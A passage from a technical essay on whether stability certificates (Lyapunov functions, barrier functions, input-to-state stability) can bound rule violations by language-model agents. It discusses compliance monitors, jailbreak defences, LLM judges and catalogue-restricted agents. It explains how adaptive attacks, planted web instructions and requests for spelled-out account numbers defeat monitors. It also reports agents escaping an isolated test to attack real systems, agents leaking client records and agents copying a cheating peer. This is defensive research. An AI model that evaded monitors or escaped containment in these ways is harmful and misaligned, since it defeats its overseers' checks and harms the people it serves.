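This matters for the pull towards compliance, because a Lyapunov function has to fall on average from high values as well as low ones. The agents in this study had no contract to pull them back, so enforcement might change the pattern. If it does not, the score does not always return to the same level. An agent might stay near full compliance if it starts there, but stay far from it after passing some threshold.

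An agent's score could tend towards 0.1 from anywhere below 0.4 and towards 0.8 from anywhere above it. A certificate for the region below 0.4 could still bound the chance of crossing the threshold within a session. But α/γ would not usefully describe such an agent, and a short test that starts from full compliance would probably miss the upper level. Something similar could happen in practice when one model takes over a long session from another.

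*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a broader measure, the Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve quantities in four groups. One group, weighted 0.30, covers the consistency of responses, including how similar the agent's answers to equivalent questions remain over time. Another, weighted 0.25, covers changes in which tools the agent uses, in what order and with what inputs.

The index measures stability rather than compliance. It would therefore class an agent as stable if it had leaked client records in the same way since its first day, and as unstable if it changed tools because its tasks had changed. If the software compares only neighbouring periods, it could also miss slow drift, since each period would closely resemble the one before. To support a certificate, such an index would need a fixed reference and a demonstrated link to the rules the agent must follow.

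### A Lyapunov monitor for token use

*I Used Lyapunov Stability Theory to Monitor LLM Agents*, by the developer vishal-dehurdle, describes a more modest application, a software library called state-harness that monitors how many tokens an agent uses. Token use normally rises in a healthy conversation because the transcript gets longer, so the library compares each turn with a running baseline. The library treats the agent as unstable if token use exceeds twice the baseline for at least three turns in a row.

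The developer reported these results from 2,367 runs, and they have not been independently replicated. In 1,886 runs on short reasoning tasks and customer-service conversations, the monitor never raised an alarm. On 37 programming tasks, where an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash explored many possible solutions, the monitor reduced the total number of steps explored from 945 to 620. Seven tasks reached the 50-step limit without the monitor, and none did with it. Adding two more components, one of which looks for changes in meaning, reduced the total only to 580.

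The agent did not solve more problems with monitoring. Over three trials, it solved 44.1 per cent without monitoring, 40.5 per cent with the full library and 45.9 per cent with a simple cap on its budget. vishal-dehurdle points out that these differences are within the variation between repeated trials. The account doesn't give the number of steps under the simple cap, so it is unclear whether the monitor saves more steps than the cap would.

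The library uses Lyapunov's idea of a quantity that should not keep growing, but it proves nothing about the agent's future behaviour. It intervenes only after the quantity grows. It also monitors cost, which may be unrelated to the rules. The financial adviser that gradually drops its risk disclosures would write shorter replies, so a monitor of token growth would not stop it.

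## From a transcript to a state, and from a score to a boundary

Every certificate described so far is a proof about a mathematical model. To apply one to a language-model agent, we need five premises:

1. The state captures whatever affects the agent's next step.
2. We know the transition law, or can at least bound it.
3. The operator can measure V on a real transcript.
4. The chosen sublevel set of V lies inside the region.
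5. The first four premises stay true while the agent is in use.

An engineer can usually defend all five for a pendulum. For an agent, each of them is open to dispute.

### What the state has to capture

Suppose the adviser has opened a client's file and then reads a web page with a hidden instruction to email the file to a stranger. The adviser has not broken any rule yet. How should we summarise its situation at this point?

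A single score, such as the drift score D, might be 0 both for an adviser that has a file open and has read untrusted text but sent no message outside, and for one that has only said good morning, although their risk at the next step is very different. A list of yes-or-no facts distinguishes the two cases by recording whether a file is open, whether untrusted text has been read, and whether a message has been sent outside. The remaining option is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the transcript. The embedding probably differs between the two cases as well, but nobody can easily tell which numbers reflect the difference in risk.

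The best argument for the single score is that a certificate can ignore most of the transcript. A condition such as E[V'] ≤ V + b has to hold given everything that has happened so far, so it's enough for b to cover the worst transcript at each score. But an estimate of b from logs covers only the average transcript. Suppose 99 in 100 transcripts with a score of 0.1 have an expected next score of 0.1. In the other one, the agent has just read planted instructions, and the expected next score is 0.6. The average next score in the logs is 0.105, which suggests b = 0.005. The condition actually requires b = 0.5, which makes the exit bound useless after two steps. An attacker can also make every transcript contain planted instructions.

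Yes-or-no facts avoid some of this. Ten of them give 1,024 possible states, few enough to count how often one leads to another. The operator can also use them to define the region exactly, for example as "no outside message once the agent has both opened a file and read untrusted text". A fact such as "a client's record has left the system" stays true for the rest of the session, while a score based on the current turn drops back to zero at the next one.

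A list leaves out whatever nobody thought to include. A date of birth, a postcode and an employer's name may each be harmless to reveal, but together they can identify a client. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) addresses this by tracking three quantities from turn to turn: how far the meaning of the conversation has moved, what the model has disclosed so far, and how much its refusals have softened. A richer summary like this makes the Markov property more plausible, and we can run a statistical test on logs to look for violations.

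Some facts are also unavailable when the agent makes its plan. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* gives the example of a care robot that must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Its plan may comply with every policy, but Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, which the robot can discover only from its sensors. No state computed from the plan alone could certify that visit. The paper concludes that intentions, surroundings and physical movement each need a separate check when the relevant information arrives.

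### A transition law, or a limit on it

Nobody has a transition law for a general-purpose agent. The most promising way to do without one is to limit what the agent's output can affect. Du and Chan describe systems in which a language model supervises a conventional controller. Every few seconds or minutes, the model chooses settings, such as a target or a constraint, and the controller acts on them at millisecond rates. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the previous settings.

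Let δ be the difference between the controller settings the model chose and the ideal ones. If the controller's output changes by at most L times any change in its settings, this error disturbs the physical system by at most L|δ|. The existing theory of input-to-state stability covers systems under bounded disturbances.

The remaining question is how large δ can be. Du and Chan assume only that a large error is improbable at each call, which gives no hard limit over a session. But the surrounding software can set one. If it accepts only room temperatures between 18 and 24 degrees, the error cannot exceed 6 degrees, whatever the model outputs. Du and Chan call their stability argument a design template, not a theorem, because each application needs its own assumptions.

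Such a limit is much harder to find for an agent with a web browser and a command line, since its output can be almost any program. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* makes this objection to shields, which are filters that let through only permitted actions. A shield built from a formal model requires knowledge of how actions affect safety, and the paper argues that the environments of language-model agents don't meet this requirement. A model of the environment may also leave out possible actions. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a supposedly isolated test had reached and attacked a real company's systems.

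### Barrier functions on learned states

If nobody can write the law down, a neural network might learn it. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat a conversation as a dynamical system. Multi-turn attacks lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages, so a filter that checks each message separately tends to miss them. A second network acts as a barrier function on an embedding of the conversation, and the software filters out messages that it predicts would push the conversation into the unsafe region.

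Hu and colleagues call the result "invariant safety". The invariance is a property of the learned model of the dialogue. It holds for a real conversation only if the model's prediction error is always too small to use up the barrier's margin, the same requirement as for errors in the pendulum's equations. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, reports that the barrier's training data came from four published attack methods used against one chat model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Those conversations cannot show that the error is small for a different chat model or a new method of attack.

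*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) intervenes inside the language model at individual tokens. Its state h is the hidden state, the list of numbers that an intermediate layer computes at each token. It trains neural networks to give a value b(h) that is non-negative for hidden states from safe responses and negative for those from unsafe ones. The labels apply to whole responses, so the harmless opening words of a harmful answer also count as unsafe.

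Let u be the change in h from one token to the next. When b falls below zero, the software replaces u with the nearest change that satisfies

∇b(h)·u + s·b(h) ≥ 0,

where ∇b(h)·u estimates how much b will change and s > 0 sets the strength of the correction. If b is positive, it may fall only in proportion to its present value. If b is negative, it has to rise.

Tran and colleagues prove that this makes the set of states with b ≥ 0 locally forward invariant, and that outside the set the violation shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes a simple model of the hidden state, in which the software fully controls how the state changes and a linear approximation is accurate over one step.

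Each token moves the state by a finite step, so the approximation can fail. Suppose the safe set is the disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, with b(h) = 1 − |h|², and the state is on its edge at (1, 0). A step of 0.5 along the tangent satisfies the inequality with equality, because the derivative of b in that direction is zero. But the step takes the state to (1, 0.5), which is outside the disc.

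The assumption of full control is also doubtful. The correction happens at layer 20, and in a standard transformer the layers below never receive the corrected state. They compute the next hidden state from the text so far, so the correction can influence it only through the token the model generates. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended property, and that it is not a strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

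Their experiments, on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, are more encouraging. On average, nine known attack methods succeeded in 6 to 51 per cent of attempts on the unprotected models, and in at most 1.3 per cent with the barriers. The training data contained the same nine methods, but with different harmful requests.

Even a perfect barrier on text would cover only part of what an agent does. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* cites a benchmark of sixteen agents with a score of 68.4 per cent for safe content and 30.4 per cent for safe behaviour.

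### A low score can hide a breach

The sublevel set has to lie inside the region, and the drift score does not meet this requirement. If the score is the share of twelve equally weighted rules that the agent is breaking, as it appears to be in Bhardwaj's experiments, one leaked client record adds only 1/12, or about 0.083.

An adviser that leaks a client's record at every turn but obeys the other eleven rules scores 0.083. GPT-5.2 under contract broke no hard rule but committed about one soft violation per turn, and it scored 0.084. Any limit on the score that accepts GPT-5.2 therefore also accepts the adviser that leaks records.

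The problem occurs with Mistral Large 3, which averaged 4.23 hard violations per session while its mean drift, 0.154, stayed under the alert threshold. With six hard rules and six turns, a session can contain at most 36 hard violations. Even if the violations were concentrated in as few sessions as possible, at least 4.23/36, or about 12 per cent, of the sessions breached the contract. A proof that mean drift stays under the threshold would not rule out these breaches.

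Giving the hard rules heavier weights has limited benefit. A single violation can push a weighted average above a limit c only if that rule's weight is greater than c. Since the weights add up to 1, six hard rules can all meet this condition only if c is below 1/6, which rules out a limit of 0.25. A limit of 0.15 leaves less than 0.10 for all the soft rules together, so the agent could break every soft rule and still be well within the limit.

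Using several scores does not solve the problem by itself. Google's *Probabilistic Governance and Telemetry Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a patent abstract, proposes a boundary in many dimensions, which it calls a "behavioral volume". A monitoring layer computes measures such as alignment scores and "drift velocity" to track how far an agent has departed from its intended behaviour. An agent could leak a record and remain inside this volume if the leak does not move any measure past the volume's edge. The abstract describes how to monitor the boundary but gives no proof that an agent stays within it.

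### Building V from the forbidden states

The repair is to start from the forbidden states and construct V so that all of them lie above the limit. Let S be a score for the soft rules, scaled so that it reaches 1 only when the soft lapses become unacceptable. Let H be 1 if the agent has broken any hard rule since the session began, and 0 otherwise. Then take

V = max(S, H),

with the region defined by V < 1. A leak now gives V = 1 whatever the other rules do, and V stays there because H never returns to zero. This makes the fourth premise true by construction, at least for every harm that someone has listed.

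Tran and colleagues use a smooth version of the same idea to combine barriers b₁, …, b_K:

B = −(1/r) ln(e^(−r·b₁) + … + e^(−r·b_K)), with r > 0.

B is never greater than the smallest barrier, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that they are all non-negative. With an average, thirteen good values could outweigh one very bad one. B is slightly conservative, since it can be up to (ln K)/r below the smallest of K barriers, or 0.026 for 14 barriers and r = 100. In the test on the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, 14 barriers were trained on separate categories of risk. Harmful responses fell from 22.8 per cent to an average of 4.7 per cent with a single barrier, and to 0.9 per cent with all 14 combined.

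The repaired V is harder to certify than D. It can jump from 0 to 1 in one turn, so enforcement has no gradual rise to counteract. At V = 0, the expected next value is at least the probability of a hard violation on the next turn, so b must be at least that large. A T-step bound then amounts to little more than T times the worst per-turn probability, which the operator still has to find. For Mistral, any valid bound on a six-turn session would be at least 12 per cent, though it would concern the breaches the operator cares about.

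People also still choose which states to forbid. Bhardwaj warns that a deployer who writes a few shallow rules may see high compliance and wrongly conclude that the agent is behaving well. A V built from the same rules would miss the same failures.

### When another model is the judge

Ordinary code can check some rules, such as whether a payment exceeded £500 or whether the agent called a forbidden tool. Professional tone and sound advice are harder to check this way, and Bhardwaj reasonably argues that a language model can judge them where keyword rules fail. But the certificate then covers only the judge's score, so if the judge misses violations, the agent can break the rule while the certificate still holds.

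The correction looks small at first. Suppose that, whenever a session contains a violation, the judge catches the first one with probability at least 1 − m. Then

P(a violation occurs) ≤ P(the judge reports a violation)/(1 − m).

If m = 0.2 and the judged risk is 1 per cent, the actual risk is at most 1.25 per cent. However, m must be the miss rate for the violations that occur in use. A judge may catch 80 per cent of leaks in a test set but miss every account number that the agent spells out in words. If an attacker asks for the number in that form, m is 1 and the inequality gives no bound.

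The formula also fails if the judge decides which replies the agent has to rewrite. Suppose 10 of every 100 draft replies break a rule and the judge catches 8 of them. The software redraws each flagged reply until one passes. Of every 92 drafts that pass, 2 break a rule, so 2.2 per cent of the released replies are violations. The judged violation rate is zero because the software has replaced every reply the judge flagged. Even with a flawless certificate for the judged score, 100 independent replies would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one real violation. To estimate the miss rate on released replies, the operator needs a separate audit, ideally by people.

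Agreement with a human expert is not enough either. Bhardwaj's target was a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If 5 per cent of the verdicts should be "violation", a judge that misses 35 per cent of these and raises no false alarms has a kappa of 0.78, so it would pass. Most of its agreement with the expert comes from the many cases with no violation.

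### Conditions that change during use

To keep conditions fixed, an operator can pin the model version, the prompt and the list of tools, erase the agent's memory after each session, and treat the certificate as expired as soon as any of these conditions changes. For a short session with a narrow task, this may be a reasonable defence of the last premise.

It fits less well with how people use agents over months. An agent with a permanent memory starts each session in a different condition, even if its model stays the same. Websites and users also change in ways the operator doesn't control. Bhardwaj points out that the reference distribution in his drift score can also become outdated. If clients start asking about tax instead of pensions, the score may rise even though the agent is behaving well. He provides no automatic way to recalibrate it.

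Small changes in the per-turn chance of a hard violation matter because the bounds multiply them by the length of the session. Suppose this chance is 0.0005, so the bound for 100 turns is 5 per cent. If a model update raises the chance to 0.002, the bound should rise to 20 per cent. But the first violation after the update takes 500 turns on average. Until then the logs look as they would if nothing had changed, so the operator may first learn of the change from a violation.

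For physical systems, a certificate can adapt. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car that has to stay in its lane on a road with uncertain grip. The equations of motion have a known form but contain an unknown parameter, which the system keeps re-estimating. Outside the real-time control loop, a language model turns the user's instructions into a definition of the safe set and into settings for the estimator.

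Let Ψ be the probability, according to the current estimate, that the car stays safe for the next T steps, and let 1 − ε be the level the user demands. At every step, the controller must choose an action for which

E[Ψ'] ≥ Ψ − a(Ψ − (1 − ε)), with a between 0 and 1.

Subtracting 1 − ε, the required level, from both sides shows that Ψ's expected excess over that level at the next step is at least (1 − a) times its current excess. So if Ψ starts above 1 − ε, its average never falls below that level. For example, with ε = 0.05 and a = 0.1, a safety probability of 0.97 can fall no lower than 0.968 on average at the next step.

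This guarantee covers only the next T steps from each moment, so it does not bound the risk over an unlimited drive. If T is 10 and ε is 0.01, the permitted risks over 1,000 steps add up to 100 per cent. The guarantee also depends on the system's current beliefs about the road, because Ψ is a probability calculated from them.

The larger obstacle for language-model agents is that Wang and colleagues' method adapts a parameter in existing equations. A parameter can represent a car's loss of grip, which changes how strongly the car responds to the steering wheel. But a new email tool gives the adviser an action that the old model didn't include, and no value of an existing parameter can represent that action.

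### An adversary who chooses the disturbance

Random noise pushes in all directions and mostly cancels out, but an attacker can push the same way every time. In the earlier drift-equation example, the score took an average of 670 turns to rise from its mean of 0.10 to the limit of 0.25.

Suppose an attacker adds 0.04 per turn. This is a third more than the standard deviation of the ordinary noise, so no single addition looks unusual. The score now converges to (0.02 + 0.04)/0.2 = 0.30 instead of 0.02/0.2 = 0.10, and even without noise it crosses the limit after seven turns. The original tail bound still gives 0.7 per cent, because it averages over noise that has no preferred direction.

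A worst-case certificate avoids this weakness, but it requires a hard limit on disturbances, and planted instructions make it doubtful that such a limit exists. The surrounding software would have to impose one by blocking the harmful action.

The performance of the learned barriers of Tran and colleagues depends heavily on the choice of disturbance. Besides the nine attacks in the training data, they tried an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that defeat the defended model. Without the barriers, it succeeded in 62 to 74 per cent of attempts. With them, the rate was 1.6 per cent for Llama2-7B, 20 per cent for Ministral-8B, 25 per cent for Qwen2-1.5B and 53 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma is the model on which none of the nine known attacks had succeeded, so testing on those attacks did not reveal its weakness to the adaptive one.

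A stronger correction lowers these figures but makes the model considerably less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising the strength s from 0.01 to 0.3 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25 to 1.3 per cent. It also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 29 to 70 per cent and lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 56 to 44 per cent.

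## Certificates for restricted action sets and for groups of agents

Many of these difficulties come from how much an agent is free to do. An operator can avoid some of them by letting the model choose only from a finite catalogue of actions that ordinary software computes and carries out.

Let A be the catalogue, and let F(x, a, w) be the state that follows x after action a and disturbance w. If

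V(F(x, a, w)) ≤ V(x) for every action a in A and every allowed w,

then V never rises, whichever actions the model picks. The choice can depend on the whole transcript, the sampling temperature or an attacker's planted instructions without affecting the proof. The operator still needs a transition law, but only for the system that the actions change, not for the language model.

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) list what an agent inside a control loop might be able to change: the controller's parameters, the control strategy, the tools, the decision architecture and even the objective. Restricting the agent to a catalogue of permitted actions can remove most of this authority.

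### A catalogue of security settings

*Stable Agentic Control* (2026) applies the idea to cyber defence. The agent configures endpoint detection and response software, which watches a company's computers and blocks suspicious activity. Deterministic tools analyse the attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take through the network. They also update the defender's beliefs from sensor data and work out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence. The language model then selects from the catalogue.

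The main quantity is the game value, the attacker's expected payoff after choosing the best reply. Suppose one route into a network is worth 6 to the attacker and another is worth 4, so the game value is 6. If a new rule halves the value of the first route to 3, the attacker switches to the second and the game value falls to 4.

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes a later version with 26 policies, most of which the agent can set to block, log only or off. Each change uses part of a budget of 0.66 per round, and switching a policy straight from off to block uses 0.33. Before deployment, a deterministic check tests whether the agent's proposal fits the budget, contains only policies from the catalogue and does not raise the game value. If the proposal fails, the software deploys the next-best option that passes, or nothing. The check therefore prevents the defender's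 own changes from raising the calculated game value, even if the language model chooses badly.

### Input-to-state stability

The attacker also acts, and may push the game value up. *Stable Agentic Control* therefore proves input-to-state stability, under which the state eventually stays within a distance set by the size of the disturbance. For a system that moves in steps, the definition is

|xₙ| ≤ β(|x₀|, n) + g(the largest |w| so far).

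The first term is the influence of the starting point, and it shrinks to zero as n grows. The function g starts at g(0) = 0 and increases with the disturbance.

The earlier example e' = 0.8e + w has this property, because

|eₙ| ≤ 0.8ⁿ|e₀| + 5 × (the largest |w| so far).

The factor 5 is 1/(1 − 0.8), so disturbances of up to 0.05 again give a distance of 0.25. If the disturbances double, so does the distance. One proof covers disturbances of every size without any assumption about their distribution, so it also covers an adversary who always pushes in the same direction. The proof gives a fixed region only if the operator limits the size of the disturbances.

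A finite catalogue of attacks supplies that limit, since one of them must have the largest effect. A finite set of defences on a fixed attack graph also has a largest game value, so the game value is always bounded, and a proven bound is useful only if it is well below that maximum.

### What Lean checked and what the experiments found

The certificate is a composite Lyapunov function. It combines the game value with the defender's confidence in its estimates, and Prinos and Brush give the two equal weight. *Stable Agentic Control* uses it to prove three properties in Lean 4:

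- controllability, meaning that the defender can steer the system;
- observability, meaning that the defender can work out the state from incomplete sensor data;
- input-to-state stability against an intelligent adversary.

The proof contains no "sorry", which is Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Two corollaries extend the certificate to any controller or adversary that chooses from the catalogues.

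Lean verifies that these conclusions follow from the definitions. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) presents a library of such proofs and describes how Lean's small kernel re-checks a certificate against the formal definitions. This process does not compare the definitions with a computer network.

*Stable Agentic Control* reports that its claims held with a margin on 282 attack graphs from real enterprises. On paired attack and defence data, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the game value by 59 per cent compared with a deterministic greedy baseline. The result was identical in 40 runs at four temperatures. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced worse game values but stayed within the catalogue in another 40 runs.

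The 59 per cent is evidence that the model chose well among the available settings, judged by the calculated game value. The Haiku result mainly tests the software, because an agent cannot leave a catalogue that the software enforces. It also shows that an agent can stay inside the catalogue and still mount a mediocre defence.

Horizon3 (2026), the company behind the research, makes broader claims. It says every policy change strictly improved the defence, "with no risk of regression", and that its product can now tune defences in live environments with that assurance. It also says the system stays stable when attackers try new tactics, but the corollary covers only adversaries drawn from the catalogue.

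### From the attack graph to a live network

Prinos and Brush, who work at the same company, tested a version of the architecture on a laboratory network of eight machines. Microsoft Defender XDR protected the network, and an automated penetration tester attacked it. Two agents took turns choosing the settings, one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other on a small security model from Cisco.

The rules that the agents deployed produced only 1.8 per cent of the observed blocks for Claude and 0.7 per cent for the Cisco model. The rest came from Microsoft's automated response, which the agents could not configure. These shares may be too low, because the telemetry reports at most one event per process per hour for the rules. But a rule against credential theft fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows processes rather than the attacker's tools.

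A proof about the calculated game value may not hold for the real one. In the example with two routes, if the new rule never fires on the real attack, the calculated value still falls from 6 to 4, but the real value remains 6. In one trial, the last change the software deployed switched two of the agent's three rules from blocking to logging only. The check permits this if the calculated game value doesn't rise, whatever the effect on a real intruder.

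The network also behaved differently under the same settings. Microsoft's automated response produced 111 blocking events in a baseline test on 18 May and 991 in another on 20 May. Alerts left over from previous tests may explain part of the increase, since the researchers later found that they had to clear old alerts between runs. They had already switched off Microsoft's cloud-based protection because it changes regardless of what the agent does.

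For the real network, the architecture can guarantee that the agent changes only listed settings and stays within its budget, provided the enforcement software works. The theorem that these changes make intrusion harder applies only to the attack graph. The theorem also leaves out the harm from blocking legitimate programs, except as far as the transition costs reflect it.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) states this limit. Its Lean-backed guarantee covers "modeled, mediated effects" and holds for any agent behaviour, even if an attacker controls the model. It assumes that every relevant effect passes through the enforcement barrier and that the software correctly identifies what each action does. A catalogue makes both assumptions easier to defend. A tool that accepts arbitrary shell commands makes them hard to defend again, because that one catalogue entry can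 do almost anything. The adviser could choose from approved products and have software attach the risk disclosure, but the catalogue would not cover the adviser's free-text explanation.

### Two agents that are stable only apart

Microsoft's automated response was in effect a second agent on the same network. When agents affect one another, certifying each one separately may prove nothing about the group.

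Let d₁ and d₂ be the deviations of two agents from their specifications. Alone, each obeys d' = 0.8d, so its deviation shrinks by a fifth per step and V = d is a valid Lyapunov function. Now let each agent also pick up 0.3 of the other's deviation:

d₁' = 0.8d₁ + 0.3d₂
d₂' = 0.8d₂ + 0.3d₁

Adding the two lines shows that the total deviation grows by a factor of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per step. If both deviations start at 0.1, they pass 1 after 25 steps. With a coupling of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the factor is 0.9 and both deviations shrink towards zero. Each agent's separate certificate is the same in both cases because it was proved with the other agent absent.

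Input-to-state stability distinguishes the cases. If the second agent's deviation never exceeds m, the first agent's settles at or below 0.3m/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5m. The second agent responds to the first in the same way, so a trip around the loop multiplies the deviation by up to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. With a coupling of 0.1, that factor is at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The small-gain theorem, which *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* also formalises, guarantees stability when this product is below 1, which here means a coupling below 0.2. If the couplings differ, their product must be below 0.04, so 0.3 in one direction is safe if the other is 0.1.

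One-way influence is less dangerous. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) builds on the known result that a chain of input-to-state stable systems, each feeding into the next, is itself input-to-state stable. Suppose the first agent passes 0.3 of its deviation to the second at each step and receives nothing back. If they start with deviations of 1 and 0, the second agent's deviation rises to about 0.61 after four steps and then fades. The pair is stable, but the second agent would still breach a limit of 0.5.

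For larger groups with known equations, software can search for the certificates and the couplings together. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) uses a learner-verifier loop to train a neural Lyapunov function for each subsystem and a matrix of non-negative coupling coefficients. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) uses a similar loop to train controllers that reach a target and avoid unsafe states. Both methods need a transition law, which language-model agents lack.

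### Nagaraj's joint certificates

Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, proposes a joint condition for institutions that run several self-adapting models. His equation for agent k is

dWₖ = (−rWₖ + c Σⱼ Aₖⱼ(Φ − Wⱼ))dt + σ dBₖ.

Here Wₖ is a list of numbers describing how far the agent has moved, r is its rate of self-correction, and Φ is a target that all the agents share. The interaction matrix A records how much each agent responds to each of the others, with every row adding up to 1. The coupling strength is c, and the last term is normally distributed noise. (Nagaraj writes α and γ for r and c.)

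The joint Lyapunov function is half the sum of the squared deviations. Self-correction makes it fall in proportion to r, and coupling can make it rise in proportion to c|λ|, where λ is the most negative eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix (A + Aᵀ)/2. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a particular pattern of deviations. Hence the joint condition is

c < r/|λ|.

For two agents, λ = −1, so the coupling must be weaker than the self-correction. When this condition holds, the long-run average of the joint function is finite. This is a Foster–Lyapunov guarantee, but because the noise is normally distributed, the group still eventually leaves any bounded region.

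Nagaraj compares three networks of five agents with r = 0.1. In the star, four agents interact only with a central one.

| Network | Certificate allows c below | Exact threshold | Threshold in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent linked to every other | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.404 |
| Ring | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| Star | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The certificate is stricter than necessary for the star, but it never passes an unstable network.

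This ranking depends on the minus sign in the term −cAₖⱼWⱼ, which pushes each agent in the opposite direction to the others' deviations, although Nagaraj describes the term as a pull towards them. Agents that deviate in the same direction therefore correct one another, and the instability appears when they move apart. Modelling agents that copy one another, like the pair with the coupling of 0.3, requires a plus sign. The threshold is then c = r for all three networks, so the fully linked one loses its advantage. At r = 0.1 and c = 0.2, five fully linked agents would meet the certificate's condition, but if they copy one another, their common deviation grows by about 10 per cent per unit of time.

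Real agents may not fit either sign. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could read a message from a peer that was cheating. Two Claude models never cheated, and they told the user about the peer in most of their final reports. The other models did so in at most 20 per cent of theirs. A coupling estimated for one model would therefore be a poor guide to another. Only two agents confronted the peer, so a matrix of influences between agents would also leave out the main response, which was to tell the user.

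Nagaraj also worries that a shared component, such as a common training signal, could push every agent in the same direction while each looks acceptable on its own. He simulated ten uncoupled agents with a small common push. None exceeded its individual limit of twice the normal level, but their total exceeded the joint limit of 1.5 times the normal level.

The different limits explain this result. The total and the average agent were both about 1.66 times their normal levels. With an individual limit of 1.5 times the normal level, nine of the ten agents would have raised an alarm. Pooling does help with noise, because independent noise partly cancels in an average of ten agents. The average has about a third of the noise of a single agent, so the operator can set a tighter joint limit without more false alarms.

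Nagaraj simulated the linear equation itself and did not test a real system. He says the simulations check his analysis of the model and are not evidence that production systems obey it. He also proposes a cryptographic proof that would let a firm show that its interaction matrix meets the condition without revealing the matrix. The proof would cover only the matrix the firm declares, so somebody would still have to establish that this matrix describes the agents.

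### Chains of contracts

Bhardwaj's contract framework instead covers groups of agents that work in sequence, each passing its output to the next. Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which individual contracts combine into a guarantee for the chain. The agents' interfaces must match, each agent must receive what its contract assumes, the agents' governance rules must agree, and recovery in one agent must be independent of recovery in the others.

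The guarantee then multiplies probabilities. Suppose each of five agents keeps its contract with probability 0.95, and each of the four handoffs between them succeeds with probability 0.98. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is

0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.714.

This calculation assumes conditional independence, so that each agent is as reliable after the earlier links have succeeded as it is on average. That can fail if, for example, the first agent keeps its contract by passing every difficult request to the second. Without the assumption, we can only add up the probabilities of failure, which guarantees

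1 − 5 × 0.05 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.67.

The chain succeeds with exactly this probability if no two links fail in the same session. The gap between the two methods is small, and it almost vanishes for reliable links. If each of the nine links succeeds with probability 0.9945, both methods give about 0.95, so an operator gains little from assuming independence.

The independence assumption is doubtful for agents that share one underlying model, because they share its weaknesses. A planted instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. Shared failures can nevertheless make a flawless run more likely. If the same 5 per cent of sessions defeat all five agents, all five keep their contracts in 95 per cent of sessions, compared with 77 per cent if each agent failed independently in 5 per cent of sessions.

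Shared failures do more harm when one agent is supposed to check another. If an adviser and its reviewer each fail in 5 per cent of sessions, and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.25 per cent. If they always fail together, both fail in 5 per cent, twenty times as often. An attacker who finds the shared weakness can raise that rate further by triggering the weakness in every session.

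A shared model also makes the inputs to the calculation less reliable. If an update lowers one agent's reliability from 0.95 to 0.90, the product falls from 0.714 to 0.676. If all five agents use the updated model, the product falls to 0.545.

Both 0.714 and 0.67 also hold only if each agent's reliability is 0.95 inside the chain, which a test of the agent on its own may not measure. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that an agent often continues drift it sees in its history. An upstream agent could stay within the tolerance of its soft rules and still hand over a transcript that makes the next agent more likely to break a hard rule. Bhardwaj's live sessions all tested a single adviser, so they provide no estimate of this effect. If a later agent can send work back to an earlier one, the chain becomes a loop, and deviations can grow with each pass, as they did for the two coupled agents.

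## Bounding the chance of an irreversible action from logs

Even with a restricted catalogue, someone has to know how the environment responds to each action. The agent's own logs are one possible source, since they record each action and what happened next. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses such logs to bound the probability that an agent does something irreversible during a task. The bound applies to any language model behind the same shield, so an operator can replace the model without a new proof.

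### From a transcript to a finite model

The operator first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, that software can compute from the transcript. In Baheri and Wei's file-system example, the predicates record whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. Together, their values form the abstract state. Four predicates give 16 states, and with six tools there are 96 combinations of state and action.

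An action is a type of tool call. It can include details that matter for safety, so "delete a log" and "delete a temporary file" may count as different actions. One action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task.

The shield lists the permitted actions for each abstract state, always including HALT. If the agent proposes any other action, the software can either end the task or refuse the action and ask again. A refused proposal changes nothing in the environment and does not count as a step.

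As with the catalogue of security settings, the language model may choose among the permitted actions for any reason. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead learns a Markov chain from one agent's traces, so its probabilities describe that agent and may be wrong for its successor.

### Four assumptions and a list of outcomes

Baheri and Wei make four assumptions:

1. The next abstract state depends only on the present abstract state and the action, with probabilities that do not change over time.
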